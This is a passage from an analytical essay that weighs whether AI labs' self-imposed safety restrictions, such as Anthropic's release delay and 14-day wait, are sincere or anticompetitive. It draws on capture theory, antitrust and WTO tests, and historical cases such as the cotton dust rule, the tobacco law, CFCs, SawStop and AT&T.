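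Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the reassigned staff included several of the most senior leaders of its work on more capable models. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better AI models.

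Each part has a cost, and each can also pay some of it back:

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | What may come back |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | An earlier start on its next model | Time to protect the model from theft, including by competitors |
| Staff moved to safety work | Faster progress on new abilities | Fewer security failures, and safeguards that it needs before a launch |
| Pause in general releases | Sales of new models | Less misuse, and less blame for it |
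| 14-day wait | Two weeks of its best research tool, for every frontier model | Goodwill, and experience with a rule it wants to see applied to rivals |

In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, the lost weeks are a sunk cost and the recurring wait is an installment cost. Much of the security work is a reducible cost, because any company with valuable secrets would want it. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff into research with little commercial return would be a clearer signal. Delaney and colleagues give the example of deliberately building small models that misbehave, to study the problem. They found only one such paper among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024.

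Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, as *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* estimated, a six-week delay to its next release could erase it. But Dearnaley points out that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its main competitor.

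The direct loss of sales is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models during a delay. At the rate expected for the second quarter, it takes in about $5 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $500 million. That is a lot of money, but a company could plausibly accept the loss for the sake of a good reputation just after a record stock market debut.

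Investors did not seem to mind. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at the offering, so the 8% rise was worth roughly $130 billion. If the announcement caused all of it, shareholders expected the slowdown to earn Anthropic more than it cost, and a lab indifferent to safety would have wanted it too.

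However, one morning's share price is weak evidence for that. Nolan describes rumors the weekend before that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and those rumors could also have moved the price. Investors may have cared more about the mention of a next model than about the delay. Amodei also could not have counted on an 8% rise.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. In that case Anthropic would give up almost nothing by delaying. Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. That is a reasonable guess, but insiders could easily excuse a planned gap in the schedule, and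 outsiders would struggle to recognize one. Evaluators with access to the training schedule could determine whether the delay was real.

### How much the delay slows the danger

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what the slowdown would achieve. The group simulates progress at a leading lab, where better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. It then compares the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones with and without a given policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, it reports medians from a wide range of possible outcomes.

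In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for how long the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The training run can then use whatever the researchers have learned.

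The 14-day wait does more, because it applies again to every new model. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about 2 weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this longer wait would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

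These forecasts don't measure everything the delay was for. Anthropic said it needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft without changing the date of any milestone.

The forecast is more damaging to Amodei's claim about how much Anthropic is sacrificing. If the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days in the race to the most powerful models, it could still lose six weeks of sales from the next model, so the two estimates are compatible. But its main sacrifice would then be lost sales, which are the loss a better reputation can most easily make up for.

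### Critics who find the restrictions too weak

Other critics think the restrictions do too little to be about safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, an estimate he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each generation delays that point by only 84 days. He also thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay or stop regardless of what competitors do.

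Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that a company can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland partly disagrees with both men. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a deal with China, and would resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Yet he calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the method.

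A sincere person could take any of the three positions, because much of this dispute is about how large the danger is and what a single company can do about it. A lab's refusal to stop shows that it thinks stopping alone isn't worth the sacrifice. It might think so because it cares little about the danger, or because it expects a rival to carry on.

Anthropic's broken promise is harder to excuse. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing risks from its models, Anthropic had promised to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. The third version weakened that promise, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. Since February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially dangerous model if rivals are close to matching it.

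The change makes sense in Dearnaley's terms, because once competitors have nearly caught up, a company gives up more and prevents less harm by holding a model back. But the original promise was meant to bind the company, and such a promise works as a signal only if breaking it hurts. Anthropic dropped the promise in February and nine months later raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*) in the largest stock offering on record. Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt the company much. Outsiders should therefore put less trust in its later voluntary promises, including the 14-day wait, which Anthropic describes as an experiment.

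The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She had always had a low opinion of its policy, which in her view neglected the harm that chatbots already do.

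On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitments, said that the company pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and accused it of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

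More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, but they did not all agree on what the problem was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares presumably wants Anthropic to slow down, while Verdon presumably objects to its power. A few signatories also have something to gain, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. That doesn't make the charges false, but it would be odd to question Anthropic's motives and not his.

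Some of the best evidence of sincerity comes from people who think Anthropic is failing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September 2026 because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Axios, Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Such an admission is unlikely to be marketing, although Fortune (2026) reported that some observers had already wondered whether Anthropic's warnings were meant to stir up hype before its stock offering.

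So the critics can be right that the restrictions are inadequate even if they are wrong about the motive. They complain that the restrictions don't go far enough, whereas industrial economists who suspect a lab of holding off rivals expect its restrictions to go further than the danger requires. Both could be right about the same company if it restricts others too much and itself too little.

The waiting period may be an example. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 for Anthropic. A self-interested lab would do that, and so would a sincere one that feared losing its lead to a less careful competitor. The two would behave differently if competitors voluntarily accepted the longer wait, because the sincere lab would then lose its main reason for stopping at 14 days.

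## The case for judging fit and effects instead of motives

Many restrictions, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, reveal little about a lab's motives. The third view is therefore to mostly set motives aside and judge a restriction by things outsiders can often find out, namely whether it suits the danger the company cites and how it affects customers and competitors. Courts and trade tribunals, which have long had to judge suspicious restrictions, rely heavily on such tests.

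### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House price-stability council to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators how to avoid needless costs, but was surprised to find that many already knew quite a bit of economics and that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

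In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle explained more fully how each group supplies something the other lacks. Baptists give politicians a moral reason to pass the law and then monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. Bootleggers spend some of their profits on politics. The two groups don't have to like each other or even talk. The arrangement lasts because anyone who wants to repeal the law has to defeat both of them. Yandle thought reform was more likely when circumstances changed, such as when a new technology made the rule a burden for the companies it had protected.

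A Sunday closing law therefore has no single motive to discover, but one can still ask whether it reduces drinking. Its details also show whose interests it serves. Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because they want to sell alcohol without competition from legal sellers. Other details he treated as clues include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and *grandfather clauses*, which exempt existing producers from a new rule.

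The theory is less useful for telling good rules from bad ones. Yandle himself wrote that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), another economist with long experience in government agreed that the pattern is universal, though the moral arguments that win vary between administrations. If almost every rule enriches somebody, finding a beneficiary is almost no evidence that a rule is bad. An AI lab can also be both bootlegger and Baptist, with staff who fear a catastrophe and shareholders who profit from the precautions.

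### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. Under their definition, the industry must have diverted regulation consistently, and by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges this should

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and
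- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's profit from a rule doesn't meet this standard, because the profit could be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a good rule. Carpenter and Moss criticize Stigler for claiming that people should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter's chapter in the book, adds that an agency may do what an industry wants because the public wants the same thing.

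Direct evidence of intent can also mislead. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client against trying to abolish the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would increasingly take the industry's view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

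Carpenter and Moss's own standard requires proof of intent, so applying it still means investigating motives. But someone who can't prove intent can still use the other two parts to argue that a rule serves the public badly. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *weak capture*, in which special interests reduce a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from *strong capture*, in which the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or completely replaced. If lobbying has cut a rule's net benefit from $100 million to $60 million, repealing the rule would lose the remaining $60 million. So a critic who proves that a lab twisted a safety rule in its own favor has a reason to repair the rule, but needs a further argument for scrapping it.

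### How US courts test a business reason

Antitrust courts often hear cases in which a dominant company has shut out its rivals and gives a respectable reason for it. In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), a US Supreme Court case, independent firms had begun to repair Kodak's copiers and microfilm equipment, and Kodak limited their supply of spare parts. Kodak said, among other things, that it was protecting the quality of service, since customers might blame its machines for other firms' bad repairs. But the repair firms had evidence that their work was good. Kodak also sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, which didn't fit its stated worry about unqualified repairers. The Court found enough doubt about Kodak's reason to let the case go to trial, without deciding whether it was a pretext.

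In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington set out the order of proof in the government's case against Microsoft, which had hindered rival web browsers in order to protect its Windows monopoly:

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harms competition and thereby consumers. Harm to one or more competitors is not enough.
2. The company may then offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a more attractive product, which must not be a pretext.
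3. The plaintiff may rebut the justification.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

In cases about agreements between companies, plaintiffs can also answer a justification by naming a *less restrictive alternative*, another measure that would achieve the same aim with less harm to competition.

Under these steps, the court struck down some of Microsoft's restrictions and upheld others. Microsoft lost on leaving its browser out of the Windows tool that uninstalls programs, because it gave no reason for doing so. It said its limits on how computer makers could change the Windows desktop kept the product stable and consistent, but it never substantiated this, and the court struck down most of those limits. The court did let Microsoft stop computer makers from automatically replacing the whole desktop with their own, because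 doing so would drastically alter Microsoft's product and the ban did little harm to competition. Microsoft also won on a feature that sometimes overrode a user's choice of browser, because it gave technical reasons that the plaintiffs did not answer.

Microsoft presumably had much the same motive for all of its restrictions, since Bill Gates had written that winning browser share was a very important goal. Judging that motive could not have separated the restrictions the court allowed from those it struck down. The court said it was concerned with the effect of the conduct, and that evidence of intent mattered only as far as it helped in understanding the likely effect.

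Some antitrust lawyers and economists prefer the *no-economic-sense test*. Conduct fails this test if it would have been unprofitable without excluding rivals. Suppose a lab bars a group of customers, loses $20 million in sales, saves $5 million on monitoring them, and gains $30 million because its rivals fall behind. Without the $30 million, the lab would have lost $15 million, so the restriction fails the test.

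But a sincere lab that spent the same $15 million to prevent an attack would fail the test too. The lab's decision depends on wR + G − C. The test removes the part of the private gain, G, that comes from harming rivals, but it also leaves out wR, the value the lab puts on reducing risk. Adding that value back would require knowing how much the lab cares about safety. A harmful restriction can also pass. If the lab had saved $25 million on monitoring, it would have come out $5 million ahead even without any gain from excluding rivals, although they would have suffered just as much. So the test mostly helps to identify restrictions that ordinary business reasons can't explain and that therefore need a good safety explanation.

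Like Salop and Scheffman's model, antitrust law mostly ignores the third parties that many AI restrictions are supposed to protect. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that labs that agreed to pause development together for safety might appear to be illegally restricting output. An outsider who borrows the courts' order of proof should therefore count protection of the public as a benefit.

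### How trade law tests a health reason

Trade law already judges restrictions by their fit and effects instead of their motives. Members of the World Trade Organization may restrict imports to keep out diseases, but governments also come under pressure to use such restrictions to protect domestic producers. Unnecessary health restrictions are especially difficult trade barriers to challenge because they are so technical, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025).

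Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, saying the fish might bring in any of 24 diseases. Canada challenged the ban, and in *Australia – Salmon* (1998) the WTO's Appellate Body asked whether Australia demanded different levels of protection in comparable situations, whether the difference was arbitrary or unjustifiable, and whether it resulted in discrimination or a "disguised restriction on international trade".

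Australia admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which could carry some of the same diseases. The evidence suggested that they were at least as risky as the salmon, so the difference was unjustifiable. To decide whether the ban was also a disguised restriction, the panel had relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors, which the Appellate Body reviewed one by one:

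| What the panel relied on | What the Appellate Body made of it |
|---|---|
| Warning signal: the difference between salmon and the other fish was arbitrary | Accepted as a warning, though not as proof |
| Warning signal: the difference was large, a ban as opposed to admission | Accepted as a separate warning |
| Warning signal: Australia had no proper risk assessment | Accepted as a "strong indication" that the ban was not really about health |
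| Additional factor: the rules discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Rejected, because it repeated the first warning signal |
| Additional factor: a 1995 draft report recommended admitting salmon under conditions, and the 1996 final report reversed this without explanation | Accepted, though not sufficient alone |
| Additional factor: Australia might not control the movement of salmon inside the country as strictly | Accepted, with little weight |

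The Appellate Body found that the five remaining items together showed a disguised restriction. This conclusion was partly about purpose, but the Appellate Body reached it without determining what any Australian official privately wanted.

Australia had written a detailed report, but it did not count as a risk assessment because Australia often stated only that harm was possible. The Appellate Body required an evaluation of how likely the harm was, in words or numbers, and held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse Australia from making one. It did not require the risk to reach any minimum size. A country may choose how much risk to accept, even none, and the tribunal checks whether the country has assessed the danger and acted consistently.

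Canada also argued that Australia could have used a less restrictive alternative. Canada had to show that another measure was reasonably available, would achieve Australia's chosen level of protection, and would restrict trade significantly less. Australia's report listed several alternatives, such as admitting only fillets ready for retail sale, but did not compare how well they would work, so the Appellate Body did not have the facts to decide. A lab could similarly avoid a finding that a less restrictive alternative existed by never testing any, which is a good reason to count a missing comparison against the lab.

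Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and announced new import guidelines. Canada challenged those too (Taylor 2000, *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*).

### Questions for an AI restriction

An outsider can put much the same questions to a lab:

1. Does the restriction weaken competition, or does it only inconvenience one competitor?
2. What harm does the lab want to prevent, how likely does it think the harm is, and did it work this out before it acted?
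3. Does it treat equally dangerous uses alike, including its own?
4. Would another measure meet the lab's own safety target with less harm to competition?
5. Do the benefits outweigh the harm that remains?

A lab might forbid customers to design new proteins with its best model because somebody could design a toxin. The same lab might also have a drug discovery business that competes with some of those customers.

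If other labs sell models that are almost as good, the customers can switch and the ban barely hurts competition. But a poisoner can switch too, so the ban achieves little. If no other model can do the work, the ban protects more people but also does more damage to competition. A lab therefore can't consistently claim that its ban stops attackers but leaves researchers with plenty of other options.

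On the second question, a statement that the model "could be misused" has the same defect as Australia's report. The lab should estimate how much its model raises an attacker's chance of success compared with the protein-design software anyone can already get.

Suppose the lab still answers detailed questions about how to make known toxins. Those answers correspond to the ornamental fish, and the lab has to explain why they are less dangerous. It also has to explain why its own drug researchers may keep using the model. It might reasonably say that it supervises them closely, but outside companies that accepted the same supervision would pose a similar risk.

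The lab could use such supervision instead of the ban, by checking customers' identities, recording what they do and screening their designs. Suppose that a successful attack would do $50 billion of harm, and that the ban would prevent 90% of attacks and supervised access 80%. Supervised access is enough if the lab aims to prevent 75% of attacks. A target of 85% would require the ban, but the lab should then hold comparable uses to the same target.

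Suppose the ban costs researchers and patients $300 million a year and supervised access costs $10 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the expected annual harm is $50 million. Supervised access prevents $40 million of that, which is more than it costs, while the ban prevents $45 million, which is less than it costs. Supervised access is better than doing nothing if the annual chance of an attack is above 0.025%. The ban is better than supervised access only if that chance is above 5.8%, because its extra ten percentage points of protection are then worth more than the extra $290 million. Anyone whose estimate falls between these two figures should prefer supervised access, whatever they think of the lab's motives.

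### Objections

Motives may still matter because they affect what the lab does next. Under supervised access, someone at the lab decides who qualifies. A lab that wants to protect its drug business could approve a hospital in six days and keep a competitor waiting for six months. A test that examined only the written policy would miss this. The court in the Microsoft case accepted that knowing a company's intent can help predict effects.

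Supporters of the third view can answer that it's better to limit the lab's discretion than to guess how the lab will use it. The lab could publish its criteria, set deadlines and let an outsider hear appeals, and anyone could then compare how long different applicants wait. Motives may also be a poor guide to conduct several years later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and even a sincere lab might have done the same. But written criteria can't cover everything, because a lab constantly adjusts which requests its classifiers block and has good reason to keep some of the details from attackers. Evidence of intent is useful where discretion is that wide and hard to inspect.

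A more serious problem is that effects on rare catastrophes are hard to measure. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year without the ban and 0.01% with it, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 99% without the ban and 99.9% with it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence that the ban worked. But customers denied access could document their losses within a few months. A test that counted only measured effects would therefore be biased against restrictions that prevent rare disasters.

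Part of the answer is to measure the steps that lead to a disaster. Testers can find out how often a safeguard stops them, how many legitimate requests it blocks, and whether a novice does better with the model than with a search engine. Such tests would show whether supervised access stops 80% of attempts. If it stopped only half, the ban would become the better choice at an annual chance of about 1.5% instead of 5.8%. But these tests can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, so that number remains a matter of judgment. It may also be sensible to keep a restriction in place during a review if wrongly removing it could kill many people and wrongly keeping it would only cost money.

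A related objection is that people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, so nobody can say whether a restriction fits the danger. The protein example suggests that this disagreement sometimes doesn't matter. Supervised access is the best choice there for any estimate from 0.025% to 5.8%, so two people could differ by a factor of more than 200 and still choose the same policy. Where they would choose differently, an outsider can follow the Appellate Body and test the lab against its own stated estimate and target. A lab that cites a grave danger to turn customers away, then ignores that danger in its own work, fails the test whatever others estimate the risk to be.

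Consistency is a weaker test for the kind of lab Thompson describes, which sincerely trusts nobody but itself, because it can justify very broad restrictions on others without contradicting itself. Outsiders then have to examine the evidence for the lab's beliefs, and much of that evidence belongs to the lab. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, and a trade tribunal can hold a missing risk assessment against a government. Customers and journalists can't compel a lab to disclose anything, but they can treat its failure to publish an assessment as a warning sign.

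## Past cases where safety rules helped incumbents

Lawsuits, investigations and decades of data have revealed more about older safety rules than outsiders usually learn about an AI lab's restrictions. Economists and critics of industry often cite seven of these older rules. In four cases, a company backed or seemed to gain from a law, and in the other three, a company imposed the restriction itself.

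### Cotton dust and the stock market

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can get byssinosis, or brown lung, a disabling disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited the dust in textile mills. The industry sued to overturn the rule and lost in the Supreme Court in 1981.

Maloney and McCormick (1982) argued in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* that textile companies gained from limits on dust in their mills. They thought the limits would make all the mills cut output together, as a cartel would, and so raise the price of cloth. The companies had nevertheless fought the limits in court, presumably because they expected to lose money.

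They tested this with an *event study*, which uses share prices to estimate how investors expect an event to affect profits. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* explains that a regulation should lower the value of the regulated companies if it protects consumers from high prices. Their value may rise if producers use the regulation to reduce competition.

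Share prices also move with the whole market, so the researcher first estimates how strongly a share usually follows it:

expected return = α + β × market return.

β is the share's exposure to the market, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose that α is zero, β is 0.8 and the market rises 5%. The share should rise 4%. If it rises 7%, the abnormal return is 3%, which for a $500 million company means that investors added $15 million for some reason other than the market.

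Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly returns of fourteen textile companies during 1980, the year the standard took effect, and found positive abnormal returns. In his lecture notes *Event Studies* (2000), Maloney later called this evidence "relatively weak". He put more weight on a second finding, that the companies processing the most cotton had gained the most.

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied daily stock returns around seventeen events in the rule's history. No single event moved share prices significantly, but their best estimate was that the events together reduced cotton companies' value by about 23%. They found no advantage for larger companies.

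The second study is more convincing, partly because share prices over long periods reflect so much other news. If a group of shares typically differs from its expected return by 4% in a month, the typical error over twelve months is 4% × √12, or about 14%, so a 20% abnormal gain could easily be chance. Over two days, with a typical daily error of 1%, the typical error is 1.4%. An event study also measures only changes in what investors expect. Textile shares could have fallen during the 1970s as the rule took shape, then partly recovered in 1980 because the rule looked milder than investors had feared. In that case, both results would be correct, and the companies would have lost overall.

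OSHA's cotton dust rule may have favored large companies in the longer run. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, compared textile and clothing companies' revenue with their costs and assets from 1974 to 1991. The surviving companies became more efficient after 1981, and smaller companies bore more of the cost. However, the number of companies fell throughout the period, so this result depends partly on which ones survived. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000) reports that the number of companies with fewer than 20 employees grew by 55% between 1990 and 1996. This suggests that the rule didn't shut out newcomers, though OSHA was reviewing its own rule.

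OSHA estimates that the share of cotton textile workers with byssinosis fell from 12% just before the cotton dust rule to under 1%. Complying cost $153 million in 1977 dollars instead of the predicted $550 million, because mills bought modern machines that also raised productivity. Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, agreed that the rule had improved health for less than expected, but thought it still cost far more than the benefits were worth and that there were much more efficient ways to protect workers. Even if Viscusi is right, there is little evidence that the industry used the rule to enrich itself.

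### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris lobbied to be regulated. In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Lawmakers had worked on similar bills for years, and the Senate had passed one in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

The company said it wanted to remove uncertainty about regulation, Investor's Business Daily reported. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, an executive of its parent company, Altria, said that supporting a law to reduce the harm from smoking would strengthen its reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds said in the same article that his company considered the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Some opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according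 to Oneindia (2007).

Philip Morris had about 51% of the US market, and Reynolds, its nearest competitor, had 28%. Advertising limits make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from the leader. New products needed FDA approval, but cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 did not. Bruce Yandle considered this sort of grandfather clause a clue to whom a rule serves.

The best evidence of Philip Morris's motives comes from its own files, which litigation made public. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan that the company began in 1996 to restore its reputation, keep its political influence and recruit good staff. In a 1998 paper, its lawyers favored "reasonable" FDA authority that would let adults accept the inherent risks of smoking and make the government responsible for informing them. Glantz and colleagues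 think the company hoped this would reduce its legal liability. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that the company's market research found 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

These documents show that Philip Morris expected a large private gain, much of it from a better reputation and legal protection. Glantz and colleagues oppose the tobacco industry and chose what to quote, but the companies' behavior after the law passed supports the researchers' view. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued the FDA (see the government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2009), but Philip Morris did not join them.

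The law still did some good. It banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes, though not menthol, and let states restrict tobacco advertising. It also let the FDA require lower nicotine levels in cigarettes, but not zero. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022. Smoking was already declining before the law, and e-cigarettes arrived during the same period, so the law doesn't explain the whole drop. Glantz and colleagues list many strengths of the law and mainly object to what the industry got in return, such as nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific committee. Removing those seats would have reduced the industry's influence without giving up the rest of the law.

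### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont questioned the science, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

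DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s and largely stopped when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year DuPont endorsed international limits, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic reductions. Later that month, a panel organized by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere too, and within days DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

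*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because of its business interests. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A large company with a strong research department could expect to do well in the new market. The limits also made CFCs scarce, so producers could charge more for those they still sold.

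But the timing fits a sincere response to the evidence just as well. DuPont changed its position days after the report, and it had promised 13 years earlier to act on such evidence. It probably needed both reasons. DuPont might have disputed the science for longer if there had been no market for substitutes, but the treaty that created that market would not have existed without the science.

The public benefit was the same whichever reason mattered more. A United Nations-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Congress also reduced the private gain without losing that benefit by taxing CFCs from 1990, so the government received some of the money that producers would otherwise have made from scarcity.

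### SawStop's patented brake

The inventor Stephen Gass built a table saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade within milliseconds. Established tool makers did not take up his offers to license the system, so he and his partners founded SawStop and made their own saws. In April 2003 they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require this kind of protection on table saws. SawStop owned the patents on the best-known way to provide it.

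The proposed table saw rule addressed a real safety problem. About 26,500 people went to US emergency rooms in 2017 after touching a table saw blade, and about 2,800 of them had amputations, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). SawStop's own data included more than 7,000 activations of its system and no severe injuries. The agency estimated that its rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The benefits would still exceed the costs if the technology were only 70% effective.

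The tool industry preferred better blade guards, which its voluntary standard had required since 2010. One CPSC study suggested that blade contact was seven times as likely on saws with the older guards. But the agency found that injuries did not fall from 2010 to 2021, even as the newer guards spread, and concluded that the new guards were not enough.

The rule would also have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws, to $400 or more. Several businesses and trade associations said it would effectively create a monopoly. SawStop, which wanted the government to make this protection compulsory, had made that worry more credible by enforcing its patents. In 2015 it filed a complaint against Bosch, which sold a saw with a similar safety system, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission banned imports of Bosch's saw. The CPSC formally proposed the rule less than four months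 later.

The CPSC answered that manufacturers could use any technology that limited the cut to 3.5 millimeters. It pointed to a new system from the Felder Group, although Felder offered this only on its most expensive sliding saw. Some commenters wanted the agency to provide an open license to SawStop's patents, but only SawStop could license them.

In February 2024 SawStop offered to share one remaining key patent if the CPSC adopted the rule, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. That is some evidence of sincerity, since sharing the patent would have meant giving up some private gain. But SawStop made the offer 21 years after its petition, when some of its patents had already expired. It would have given up nothing unless the rule passed, and even then it would have kept a long head start.

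In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission called for dropping the rule, arguing that it would force every manufacturer to use one company's patented technology (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). The CPSC withdrew it on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025) and would have to publish a new proposal to try again. The agency now lists the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" (CPSC). That description contradicts its own 2023 proposal, which allowed competing systems. The objection to SawStop's gain was reasonable, but it helped defeat a rule that the CPSC had valued at more than $1 billion a year.

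### AT&T and the telephone network

For decades AT&T forbade its customers to attach any device to their telephones that the phone company had not supplied. It said outside equipment could degrade calls, damage the network and injure repair workers. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made its telephones, so the ban protected a large equipment business from competition.

AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with AT&T in 1955, but an appeals court overruled it the next year. The judges pointed out that customers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

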